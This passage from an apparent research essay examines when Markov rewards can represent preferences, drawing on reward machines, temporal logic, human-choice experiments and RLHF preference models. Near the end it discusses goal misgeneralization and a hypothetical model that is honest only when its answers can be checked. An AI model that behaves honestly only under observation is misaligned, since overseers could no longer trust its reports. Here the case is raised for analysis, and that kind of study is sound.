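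A suitable reward machine may still be hard to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes an agent that must find equipment, collect gold or platinum, and take it to a marketplace. The agent is rewarded only at the end, with 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, so one successful run yields six zeros and then a 1. An agent that can't see the machine's state can't tell why the marketplace sometimes gives a reward and sometimes doesn't. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) separates tasks like this from those in which the steps that change the machine's state also earn rewards. Only tasks of the second kind let the agent learn from the reward itself which events to remember.

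The history missing from a state sometimes affects the environment's transitions and not the goal. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for entering a room, which it can enter only after visiting another room with a key. The reward for entering is Markov, but whether the agent can enter depends on the past. If the state doesn't record the key, the same move from the corridor earns a reward only sometimes, so the reward itself seems to depend on the past. The paper's method first infers a separate machine for the environment, which then allows a smaller reward machine.

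*RM-VLM* (2026) builds these machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, so designers may not have to write them by hand. This makes rewards with memory easier to specify, but someone still has to check that the machine matches the intended task.

### Keeping a running total

A supplier that has promised exactly one delivery needs to know how many it has already made. Similarly, many attitudes to risk depend on the total reward so far, which can take infinitely many values and so doesn't fit in a reward machine. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds this total to the state and calls it the *stock*. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had used the same method in 2011 for one measure of risk.

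The stock starts at a number c₀ of the designer's choice, and after each reward r it changes from c to

(c + r)/γ

Suppose there is no discounting and the supplier starts with a stock of −1, meaning that it owes one delivery. If a delivery happens by chance on the first step, the stock rises to 0 and the supplier should make no more deliveries. Otherwise, the stock stays at −1 and the supplier should deliver on the second step. With γ = 1/2, a reward on the second step counts half as much, so the supplier would need a reward of 2 to make up for missing the first. Dividing the stock by γ accounts for this, changing it from −1 to −2.

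Marthe and colleagues' proof that dynamic programming gains no new continuous objectives from estimating the whole distribution of returns assumes that the agent doesn't know its past rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the distribution of future returns with the stock, and find that this handles many more objectives. The method is guaranteed to work in finite runs if an objective satisfies two conditions:

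- If one policy is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it is also at least as good when chance picks the start.
- Multiplying every possible return by γ never reverses a preference.

Both conditions are necessary. If either fails, there is an environment where choosing the best-looking action at each step leads to a worse policy. For endless runs with discounting, the proof also requires that small changes in the distribution of returns have proportionally small effects on the objective. Nobody knows whether this requirement is necessary. The table shows where the guarantee applies.

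| Objective | Finite runs, no discount | Finite runs, discounted | Endless runs, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest average of the worst 5% of returns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest chance of beating a target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No |

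An agent can maximize the average of its worst 5% of returns by choosing the right cut-off and minimizing the average amount by which returns fall below it.

In endless runs, an agent that maximizes its chance of beating a target may never beat it. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait and receive nothing, and its objective is to maximize the probability of a return above 0. Waiting once and then taking the reward achieves this, so waiting appears as good as taking the reward immediately. The same is true on every later step, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting will wait forever and get nothing.

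In finite runs without discounting, the method can optimize the average of *any* utility function of the return. An ordinary Markov reward can do the same if the state includes the stock. Each step's reward is the change in the utility of the stock, just as we earlier built a reward from changes in the utility of the whole trajectory. If a supplier loses 1 unit of utility for each delivery above or below the target, moving the stock from −1 to 0 gives a reward of 1, and moving it from 0 to 1 gives a reward of −1.

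Discounting is more restrictive. Exponential utility fails the second condition because a delay can reverse an agent's choice between a sure amount and a gamble. Adding only the stock to the state isn't enough in this case, but in finite runs the designer can also add the time, which lets the agent convert the stock back into its original units.

The stock can also be a list of totals. For example, we could judge each run of the robot that delivers food to two villages by the lower of the two amounts the villages actually receive. This objective meets all the conditions if the state includes a total for each village.

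Since a stock can take infinitely many values, an agent usually has to approximate. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game Pong and used the initial stock to set its target score. The same trained agent could achieve various scores within a range.

### Objectives about the whole future

The statements in *Rewarding Behaviors* concern the past, so each step's reward is known as soon as the step is over. *Linear temporal logic* instead describes an entire endless run, using the words *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until*. With □ for "always" and ♢ for "eventually", this formula means that every request for coffee is eventually followed by coffee:

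□(request → ♢coffee)

An objective of this kind ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. A finite part of a run is never enough to determine whether the robot eventually serves every request. It may still bring coffee that was requested a year ago, and even if it has served every request so far, it may never serve the next one.

A learning algorithm has a *finite-sample guarantee* if it will very probably have found a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance from the size of the environment and the required accuracy. Yang, Littman and Carbin, and separately Alur and colleagues, proved that no algorithm can have this guarantee for temporal-logic objectives in general.

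For example, suppose a vacuum must choose one of two rooms to clean forever, and the formula is □¬fall, or "never fall". One room is safe, and in the other the vacuum has a probability p of falling at each step. For any p above 0, however small, it is certain to fall eventually in the second room, so the safe room satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

Suppose a learner has N steps to explore, and p = 1/(100N). At least 99% of the time, it will finish without a fall and have no evidence about which room is dangerous. Either room could be the dangerous one, so there are two possible houses, and in at least one of them the learner will choose wrongly at least 49.5% of the time. This is true for any N, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every house.

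A discounted reward avoids the problem by giving little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for each fall, choosing the wrong room lowers the expected return by at most 10p, which is negligible when p is tiny. A formula with a deadline, such as "don't fall in the first ten steps", also avoids the problem. The Safety First preference from the previous section doesn't discount the probability of catastrophe, so it has the same problem as the formula without a deadline.

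This is a worst-case result, and engineers often know more than it assumes. If they know that any dangerous room causes a fall at least once in every million steps on average, they can calculate how much exploration is enough. But they are likely to lack this kind of knowledge about rare catastrophes.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Markov rewards have many alternatives, and it is hard to see which can replace which. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2024) compares 17 of them. In the paper, one formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of stationary policies that the other can. The paper settles whether this holds for every pair, in both directions.

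Five of the formalisms are *incomparable*, meaning that each can express an ordering that none of the other four can:

- reward machines with a fixed discount factor
- linear temporal logic
- the long-run average reward per step
- *regularized* rewards, which add a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for example to encourage randomness
- a function of the *expected* return, such as 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise

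One reason is that the expected return from a reward machine changes gradually with the policy, while temporal logic and average reward can express a sudden jump. For example, if a vacuum leaves its dock with probability ε on each step, its chance of eventually reaching the floor is 0 when ε = 0 and 1 when ε is any higher. Another is that a temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order. Average reward ignores any difference that occurs only early in a run.

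Abel and Ho list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but under the definition Subramani and colleagues use, neither is more expressive, because each can express orderings that the other can't.

Some of the results depend on technicalities. For instance, applying a function to the return of each run before averaging is as expressive as scoring whole trajectories arbitrarily. The proof chooses rewards so that every trajectory has a different return, so the trajectory can be recovered from its return. If γ = 1/10 and each possible step has its own whole-number reward from 0 to 8, a run whose first three rewards are 3, 0 and 5 has a return of 3.05…, and the later digits identify the later steps. The return therefore records the history, as an augmented state would. As Subramani and colleagues point out, computers store numbers with finite precision, so this wouldn't work for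 long runs.

The comparison also understates what reward machines can do, because it covers only policies that ignore the past. Suppose a robot cook serves one of two dishes at each meal. Under the first policy, it chooses lunch by coin flip and serves the other dish for dinner. Under the second, it flips a coin before every meal. Both policies serve each dish equally often at each meal, so an objective based only on how often the robot takes each action gives them the same value. But a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when dinner differs from lunch gives the first policy twice the expected return of the second. Objectives based on these frequencies rank near the top for stationary policies and reward machines near the bottom, but when policies can have memory, neither can express everything the other can.

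Subramani and colleagues argue that no formalism is both highly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current methods. They suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general, but acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't measure how hard any formalism is to optimize. Their proofs cover only what each formalism can express, so the trade-off is plausible but unproven. The running total is a partial exception, because it extends what an agent can optimize while keeping a form of dynamic programming.

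### Which violations memory can repair

If the state records the entire trajectory, every preference that satisfies the four axioms about gambles has a Markov reward. Adding memory to the state can therefore fix any violation of Temporal γ-indifference, although the necessary record may be enormous. It can't fix violations of the other four axioms unless the description of the outcomes also changes, because an expected return always satisfies those axioms.

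| Preference | Axiom it violates | Record that repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Different dishes for lunch and dinner | Temporal γ-indifference | What the robot served for lunch |
| Exactly one step of cleaning | Temporal γ-indifference | Whether the vacuum has cleaned zero, one or more times |
| A total as close as possible to a target | Temporal γ-indifference | The running total |
| Highest mean minus 3 times the variance | Temporal γ-indifference and Independence | Nothing repairs the full ranking |
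| Highest value for the lower of two expected returns | Independence | Nothing |
| Highest return within a limit on another expected return | Independence and Continuity | Nothing |
| Any gain in safety before any profit | Continuity | Nothing |

Subramani and colleagues reach the same limit by considering orderings of policies that no scoring of trajectories can reproduce. If an environment has finitely many possible trajectories and we judge policies only by the trajectories they produce, any such ordering must violate Independence or Continuity. They ask whether there is much to gain from formalisms that can express these orderings. For someone who accepts both axioms, there isn't, and the remaining problem is to find a record small enough to learn from.

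Designers can sometimes avoid a violation by changing what counts as a run. Suppose a company wants to limit its vans' average emissions. If each van's day is a separate run, this is a limit on an expected return, and it violates Independence. If a single run covers the whole fleet for a year, the company can cap the actual total instead. A utility function can express this cap, and including a running total in the state makes the reward Markov. The new goal is slightly different because it limits the fleet's actual emissions rather than its average emissions, but it may be closer to what the company wanted. Philosophers do something similar when they redescribe outcomes to include how they came about, which can remove an apparent violation of Independence without changing what a person would choose.

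## Evidence from human judgments and trained models

Memory can't repair violations of Transitivity or Independence. This limitation matters more if people's preferences contain such violations, which researchers have been looking for since the 1950s.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais designed the best-known test of Independence in 1953. A participant chooses between A and B twice, where X is a sum of money:

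| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | X for certain | 5X with 10% probability, X with 89%, nothing with 1% |
| Second choice | X with 11% probability, nothing with 89% | 5X with 10% probability, nothing with 90% |

In the first choice, both options include an 89% chance of X. The second choice replaces this with an 89% chance of nothing and leaves the rest alone. For someone who maximizes expected utility, A is better in either choice exactly when

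0.11u(X) > 0.1u(5X) + 0.01u(0)

so they should pick A both times or B both times. Many people instead take the sure X in the first choice and the gamble on 5X in the second.

*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people still do this when a lot of money is at stake. The participants were 955 students in Kenya. X was 100 Kenyan shillings (less than a dollar) for some and 10,000 shillings for others, whose top prize was therefore more than three times the participants' average monthly income. Those who played for real money faced only one of the two choices, because paying out one of several choices at random would have made even the sure X uncertain.

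With small real prizes, 14.8% of participants picked A in the first choice and 5.1% in the second. With large real prizes, the shares were 56.0% and 31.8%. The gap with large prizes suggests that at least 24% of people would have switched from A to B if they had faced both choices. It was more than double the gap with small prizes, although some economists had argued that violations would disappear once the stakes were high enough. Another 159 participants made both choices with large imaginary prizes, and 46% violated Independence, mostly by switching from A to B.

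The effect depends heavily on the details of the experiment. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and called the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". In its tabulated data, the share of participants who chose consistently ranges from 26% to 95%. The usual pattern is more common when the prizes are large and hypothetical. In Allais's version, moving from A to B turns an 11% chance of X into a 10% chance of 5X and a 1% chance of nothing. When experimenters instead divide that probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, people tend to switch in the opposite direction. This also violates Independence, so the design of the experiment affects which violations appear as well as how many.

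A defender of rewards could reply that winning nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a sure $80 than for someone who was unlikely to win anyway. If these are different outcomes, the choices may satisfy Independence. A reward that depends only on the money still can't represent the choices, but a reward could if the state recorded what the person had turned down.

### Circular choices

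Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for violations of Transitivity with five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The participants saw each probability as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart except by their prizes.

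Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and kept the eight who tended to choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning between the two extremes, a and e. Over five weekly sessions, these eight compared every pair of gambles 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight showed some violation of this kind, and a statistical test rejected Transitivity for five of them.

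One participant explained that he took the bigger prize when the difference in probability was small and the better chance when it was large. The drone operator who ignored small differences in safety followed the same kind of rule, which also led to circular preferences. When Tversky explained Transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own choices satisfied it. This supports the view that circular preferences are mistakes rather than goals that a reward should represent.

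It is also unclear whether the participants had circular preferences at all. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) also attribute the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis.

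One problem is that changing tastes can make someone's choices look circular overall, even if their ranking is never circular on any one occasion. Suppose someone ranks three gambles in the order a, c, e on a third of occasions, c, e, a on another third, and e, a, c on the rest. They choose a over c, c over e, and e over a two thirds of the time each. If changing tastes explain the choices, these three shares can't add up to more than 200%, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices. The first participant's shares were 70%, 60% and 85%, which add up to 215%, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess.

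Later experiments suggest that circular choices are rare unless someone designs the options to produce them. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the circular pattern that one model of this type predicts. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox and found that cycles can be the most common pattern. To see how the paradox works, take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

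- 2, 4 or 9
- 1, 6 or 8
- 3, 5 or 7

The first lottery has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. All three pay 5 on average, but someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will have cyclic preferences.

### A longer pain with a better end

Rewards add up over time, so prolonging something unpleasant should make it worse. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested this on 32 students. In a short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15°C, which most still found painful. When they chose which trial to repeat, 22 students picked the long one, as did 24 of 37 participants in a replication.

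The choice depended on how the trial ended. Students also rated their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14 during the trials. Of the 21 whose ratings fell by at least 2 points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly.

If every moment in cold water has a negative reward, the extra 30 seconds must lower the total. The reward for those seconds could be positive only if people would rather keep a hand in the water than take it out. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have stayed in. No Markov reward based on temperature alone can match both a preference for the longer trial and a preference for taking the hand out after 60 seconds.

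Kahneman and colleagues found that people's overall judgments of discomfort roughly follow the average of the worst moment and the last one. In an earlier study, people considered discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8, taken five minutes apart, much worse than ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4. The average of the worst and last ratings is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second. A Markov reward function can represent this average if the state records the worst and latest ratings. Each reward is the change in the average with the sign reversed, so the rewards for the longer series are −2, −3, −3 and 2.

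The last five minutes earn a positive reward even though they hurt. An agent trained on this reward would have a reason to add a period of milder pain to the end of every painful medical procedure. Kahneman and colleagues consider the preference for the long trial a mistake, because nothing the participants said suggested that they saw any advantage in the extra pain. A reward can therefore fit people's judgments perfectly and still represent something they don't want.

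### Judging clips by reward or by regret

The same gap between judgments and goals matters in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where engineers infer a reward function from people's comparisons instead of writing one themselves. In one version, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and says which is better. Engineers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

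Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. Let V(s) be the highest return available from state s. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, a clip's regret is

V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

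Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, and starts five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but the first has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would surely prefer the first clip, and total reward can't explain that preference.

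Knox and colleagues tested both models on comparisons from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers compared clips of a delivery agent that gained 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost more for crossing brick than ordinary road. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched human preferences more closely.

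If two clips start in the same state and both show a complete run, the value of the end state, V(end), is 0 for both, so the clip with the higher return has less regret. The return and regret models give different rankings only when the clips show parts of runs or start in different states. The experiment therefore shows that people consider where a clip leaves the agent. A sensible reward maximizer would do the same, so the result isn't evidence against Markov rewards.

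How people judge clips affects what engineers learn from their judgments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by total reward. The engineers then learn the *optimal advantage* of each action, which is how much it changes the best return still available. In the example, this is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

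Over a complete run, the advantages add up to the run's return minus V(start). Since V(start) is the same for every policy, the advantages rank policies correctly in the original environment, but they can fail if the environment changes. Suppose the bridge on the way to the goal closes. The original reward still favours a detour. Under the learned advantages, each step back from the bridge gets −2 and trying to cross gets 0, so the agent may stay at the closed bridge forever.

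Knox and colleagues also prove that comparing clips by total reward can leave out information needed to recover the reward function, because a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine choices under risk. For example, a safe action might give 0 while a risky one gives either −10 or a prize with equal probability. People who compare outcomes give the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is better on average only if the prize is 11. People who judge decisions by regret reveal which action is better, because they prefer a clip of that action even when it turns out badly.

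Changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step also leaves comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but it gives the agent a reason never to reach the goal.

### Turning comparisons into scores

RLHF usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. It gives each option y a score r(y) and predicts that a person will prefer y to z with probability

P(y beats z) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

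Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training picks the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable, and these scores then serve as the reward.

The model infers how much better one option is from how often people disagree. This gives it some of the information that von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained from choices between gambles, but the differences it infers may not match those that gambles would reveal. Nearly everyone prefers $101 to $100, so the model infers a large difference in value. If people split evenly between two careers, it infers no difference, even if they care far more about that choice than about a dollar.

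It also can't represent cycles, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes, because scores are always transitive. Suppose a chatbot can give a brief, detailed or friendly reply, and its readers fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| 3 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |

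Two thirds of readers prefer brief replies to detailed ones, two thirds prefer detailed to friendly, and two thirds prefer friendly to brief. If we compare every pair equally often, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each reply wins 2/3 of the time against one rival and 1/3 against the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so they satisfy this condition. Because the log-likelihood is concave, only equal scores do. The model therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, however much data we fit it to.

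*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward can reproduce the majority's preference between every pair of responses if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Even without a cycle, a Bradley–Terry model may be unable to match the exact percentages. If 60% prefer brief to detailed responses and 60% prefer detailed to friendly ones, a model that matches both figures must predict that 69% prefer brief to friendly. If the true figure is 60%, no Bradley–Terry model can match all three.

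The same paper shows that cycles arise under mild conditions when each person has a strict ranking. If three people rank three responses at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 12/216, or about 6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle among them is at least 44%. Real people don't rank responses at random, though, and a cycle among poor responses wouldn't stop a reward from identifying the best one.

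A cycle of this kind is also a weak objection to the reward hypothesis. Every reader in the example has a consistent ranking that a reward could represent. Only the majority's preferences form a cycle, and it's doubtful that such a majority has a goal. Giving the three replies equal scores seems a fair summary of what the readers want, even though it predicts their choices badly.

### Methods that drop the score

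A *general preference model* compares responses directly, without first scoring each one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each response by a list of numbers and uses both lists to calculate how strongly one response beats another. The only general requirement is that reversing the order of the responses reverses the sign of the result.

The model can reproduce the whole cycle by placing the three replies at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle and setting the lead of one reply over another to 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Each reply then leads the next by 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.69, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a probability of 2/3.

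In tests on four datasets with circular preferences among criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, the general model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model was right between 50% and 63% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model could not have done much better, because any set of scores gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The datasets were cyclic by design, so the results show what the models can represent but not how common cycles are.

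*Nash learning* chooses a system's behaviour using only comparisons. It treats the choice as a game between two policies, which is won by the policy whose response people prefer. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. In the chatbot example, this policy gives each reply a third of the time. Any fixed reply played against it wins 1/2, 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, depending on which reply it faces, for an average of 1/2. An ordinary Markov reward can't make this mixture the only best policy.

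Dropping the reward score isn't always an improvement. Suppose 51% of readers rank brief first, detailed second and friendly third, while 49% rank detailed first, friendly second and brief third. Brief beats each of the others with 51% of the vote, so Nash learning always chooses it. But a Bradley–Terry model gives detailed the highest score, because it wins 49% of comparisons with brief and 100% of those with friendly. Detailed is every reader's first or second choice, while brief is the last choice of almost half of them. The reward seems to give the better answer here, even though the majority's preferences contain no cycle, so a different reward could have matched them.

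### When the state is the whole text

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the whole text so far, including the user's request, and its action is the next token. The state therefore already contains the history that other agents need state augmentation to get.

Suppose a language model writes the robot cook's menu for the day. By the time it chooses dinner, the text already includes lunch, so a reward of 1 for finishing a menu with two different dishes, and 0 otherwise, is Markov. More generally, a score given to the whole response when the model finishes it can represent every preference over responses that satisfies the four axioms about gambles. Examples include a preference for exactly one joke or for an ending that refers back to the opening.

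The axiom about time is therefore no longer an obstacle within a single response, but some preferences concern several responses together. For example, a teacher might want a model to give every student in a class a different essay topic. If the model answers each student separately, no score for an individual response can express this preference, because whether a topic is a repeat depends on text that isn't in the model's input. The teacher could list the topics already used in each request, which is another way of adding memory.

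### The penalty for leaving a reference model

RLHF for language models usually starts with a trained model, the *reference model*, and penalizes the new policy for moving away from it. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y, and μ(y) the probability under the policy we are judging. Training maximizes the average over μ's responses of

r(y) − β log(μ(y)/π_ref(y))

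where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of μ from π_ref. It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

With this penalty, a reward can make almost any policy the best one, including a policy that randomizes. Suppose we want a policy π that can give exactly the same responses as the reference model, though with different probabilities. Set

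r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Substituting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves the average of −β log(μ(y)/π(y)). This average is −β times the divergence of μ from π, so its maximum is 0, reached only when μ = π.

For example, suppose a model can give a formal or a casual reply. The reference model is formal 80% of the time, and we want an even split. With β = 1, the reward is ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for a formal reply and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for a casual one.

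| Share of formal replies | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.47 | 0.22 | −0.69 |
| 80% (the reference model) | −0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.92 | 1.61 | −0.69 |

Without the penalty, the best policy would be to give only casual replies. With it, the even split is the only best policy.

The two policies must give nonzero probability to the same responses because no finite reward can reduce a response's probability to zero. If the reference model gives an unwanted response 20% of the time, reducing this to one in a million requires a reward 12.4 lower than the alternative's, again with β = 1.

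As with the reward of 1 for each correct action and 0 for the rest, the designer must already know the wanted policy to write this one. The formula is still useful for training. *Direct preference optimization*, a popular method, substitutes it for the score in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy directly to fit people's comparisons. But this method has the same problem with cycles. If the brief, detailed and friendly replies get equal scores, the best policy is the reference model itself, even if it gives the brief reply 80% of the time.

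The penalty also prevents the designer from ranking the failures freely. For any reward, the total equals a constant minus β times the divergence of μ from the best policy, so choosing the best policy fixes the order of all the others. In the table, giving only formal replies and giving only casual ones tie for last place. A designer who considers constant formality the less serious failure can't express this by adjusting β, only by changing the best policy. An ordinary reward can rank constant formality above constant casualness, though it can't make the even split the only best policy. This fits Subramani and colleagues' finding that regularized rewards and several other formalisms can each express orderings that the others can't.

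### Safety limits and neglected groups

Some training methods for language models keep several objectives separate because a fixed weighted sum doesn't express what the designer wants. Safe RLHF (2023) learns a reward from judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost from judgments of harm, then maximizes the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. During training, the weight on the cost rises when the expected cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't, much like the changing weight λ in Szepesvári's simulation. Safe RLHF trained a seven-billion-parameter model in three rounds and reported that the model's replies became more helpful and less harmful.

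The experiment shows that constrained training can work, but not that people want the goal it represents. As with the delivery van, a limit on an average lets harmless replies offset harmful ones, so it won't satisfy someone who wants every reply to be safe.

MaxMin-RLHF (2024) addresses disagreement between groups. Suppose 80% of readers prefer brief replies and 20% prefer detailed ones, with equally strong preferences. A reward learned from everyone's comparisons favours brief replies, and a model that maximizes it never writes detailed ones. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward for each group and maximizes the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, so in this example the model gives brief and detailed replies equally often. MaxMin-RLHF reports better results for minority groups without worse results for the majority.

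A designer may not need to maximize the lowest reward across groups if the model can identify each reader's group. If a reader writes "keep it short", the request distinguishes the two groups, and a model trained with an ordinary reward can give each group the kind of reply it prefers. An even mixture gives every reader the wrong kind of reply half the time. The case for maximizing the lowest reward is stronger when all the groups must share one result, such as a town's plan for jobs and parks.

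### Agents that learned a different goal

An agent can also receive a correct reward and learn to pursue something else, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example from a video game in which the agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level and continued to do so when the coin was somewhere else.

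If the coin is at the end of every training level, and the agent can't reach one without the other, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end give every policy the same return. Training on those levels therefore can't distinguish between the two goals. The coin reward also ranks behaviour correctly in the new levels, but the agent never trained on them.

*Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes two other early experiments. In one, agents used keys to open chests, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agents still collected all the keys, although half were useless. In the other, an agent was rewarded for chopping down trees. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. As it became more skilled, it cut down every tree and earned nothing for a long time. Because it kept training after its habit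 stopped earning reward, it eventually learned to chop at a sustainable rate.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more recent way to prevent such failures, using a simulated mouse that should find cheese, which is usually in a corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one training level out of 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner still succeeds in 99.9% of levels, so maximizing the average return does little to change this behavior. *Minimax regret* training instead aims to minimize the largest regret on any level. The mouse that runs to the corner misses the cheese in the unusual level, so its largest regret is as high as it can be.

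A trained mouse that does badly in the unusual levels might be pursuing the wrong goal, or it might be incompetent. To find out which, the researchers also scored each policy with a second reward, never used for training, that gives 1 the first time the mouse reaches the corner. The results suggested that the mice that failed to get the cheese could still reach the corner and had therefore learned the wrong goal.

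*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which goal an agent will pursue in an unfamiliar environment. It trains some agents to reach a single object and others to reach two different objects in sequence, then derives a preference function from their behaviour in new environments. This reverses the usual problem, because the researchers know the reward and have to discover the preference. If an agent's choices were circular, no preference function could assign scores that matched them, even though every training reward was a single number.

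## Whether reinforcement learning can instill any value

Some people hope that engineers can solve the technical problem of aligning AI first and load in whatever values they like afterwards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, names this idea the "simple thesis" and doubts it, partly because reinforcement learning maximizes something and many moral theories don't. The theorems seem to support him, since many preferences have no Markov reward. But the claim that reinforcement learning can instill any value could mean at least four things:

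1. In a known environment, some reward makes the wanted behaviour optimal.
2. In a known environment, some reward ranks all behaviour, good and bad, as the value does.
3. A single reward does this in every environment.
4. Training on that reward produces a system that holds the value.

The claim about optimal behaviour is almost always true. A designer can make any stationary deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for any other. If the wanted behaviour depends on the past, the designer can add memory to the state. If it requires randomness, a penalty for departing from a reference model can make most mixtures of actions uniquely optimal.

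The claim about ranking all behaviour is often false. Abel and colleagues' theorem gives counterexamples when the states are held fixed, such as the family that won't eat the same dish twice in a day. Skalse and Abate give many more for goals that combine several objectives.

Whether a single reward can express a value in every environment depends on whether the value concerns what happens or what could happen. Bowling and colleagues define goals independently of the environment, so if a preference satisfies their five axioms, one reward and one discount function rank policies correctly in every environment. Skalse and Abate's theorem on modal tasks rules out such a reward for values about what could happen, such as always being able to return.

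None of the theorems applies to the claim about training, because they relate reward functions to rankings and involve no learning algorithm, network or training examples. Suppose engineers reward a model for honest answers and can check the answer to every training question. A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when someone can check get the same return in training. The reward function ranks the always-honest model higher on questions that nobody can check, but training never uses that comparison. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin failed in the same way.

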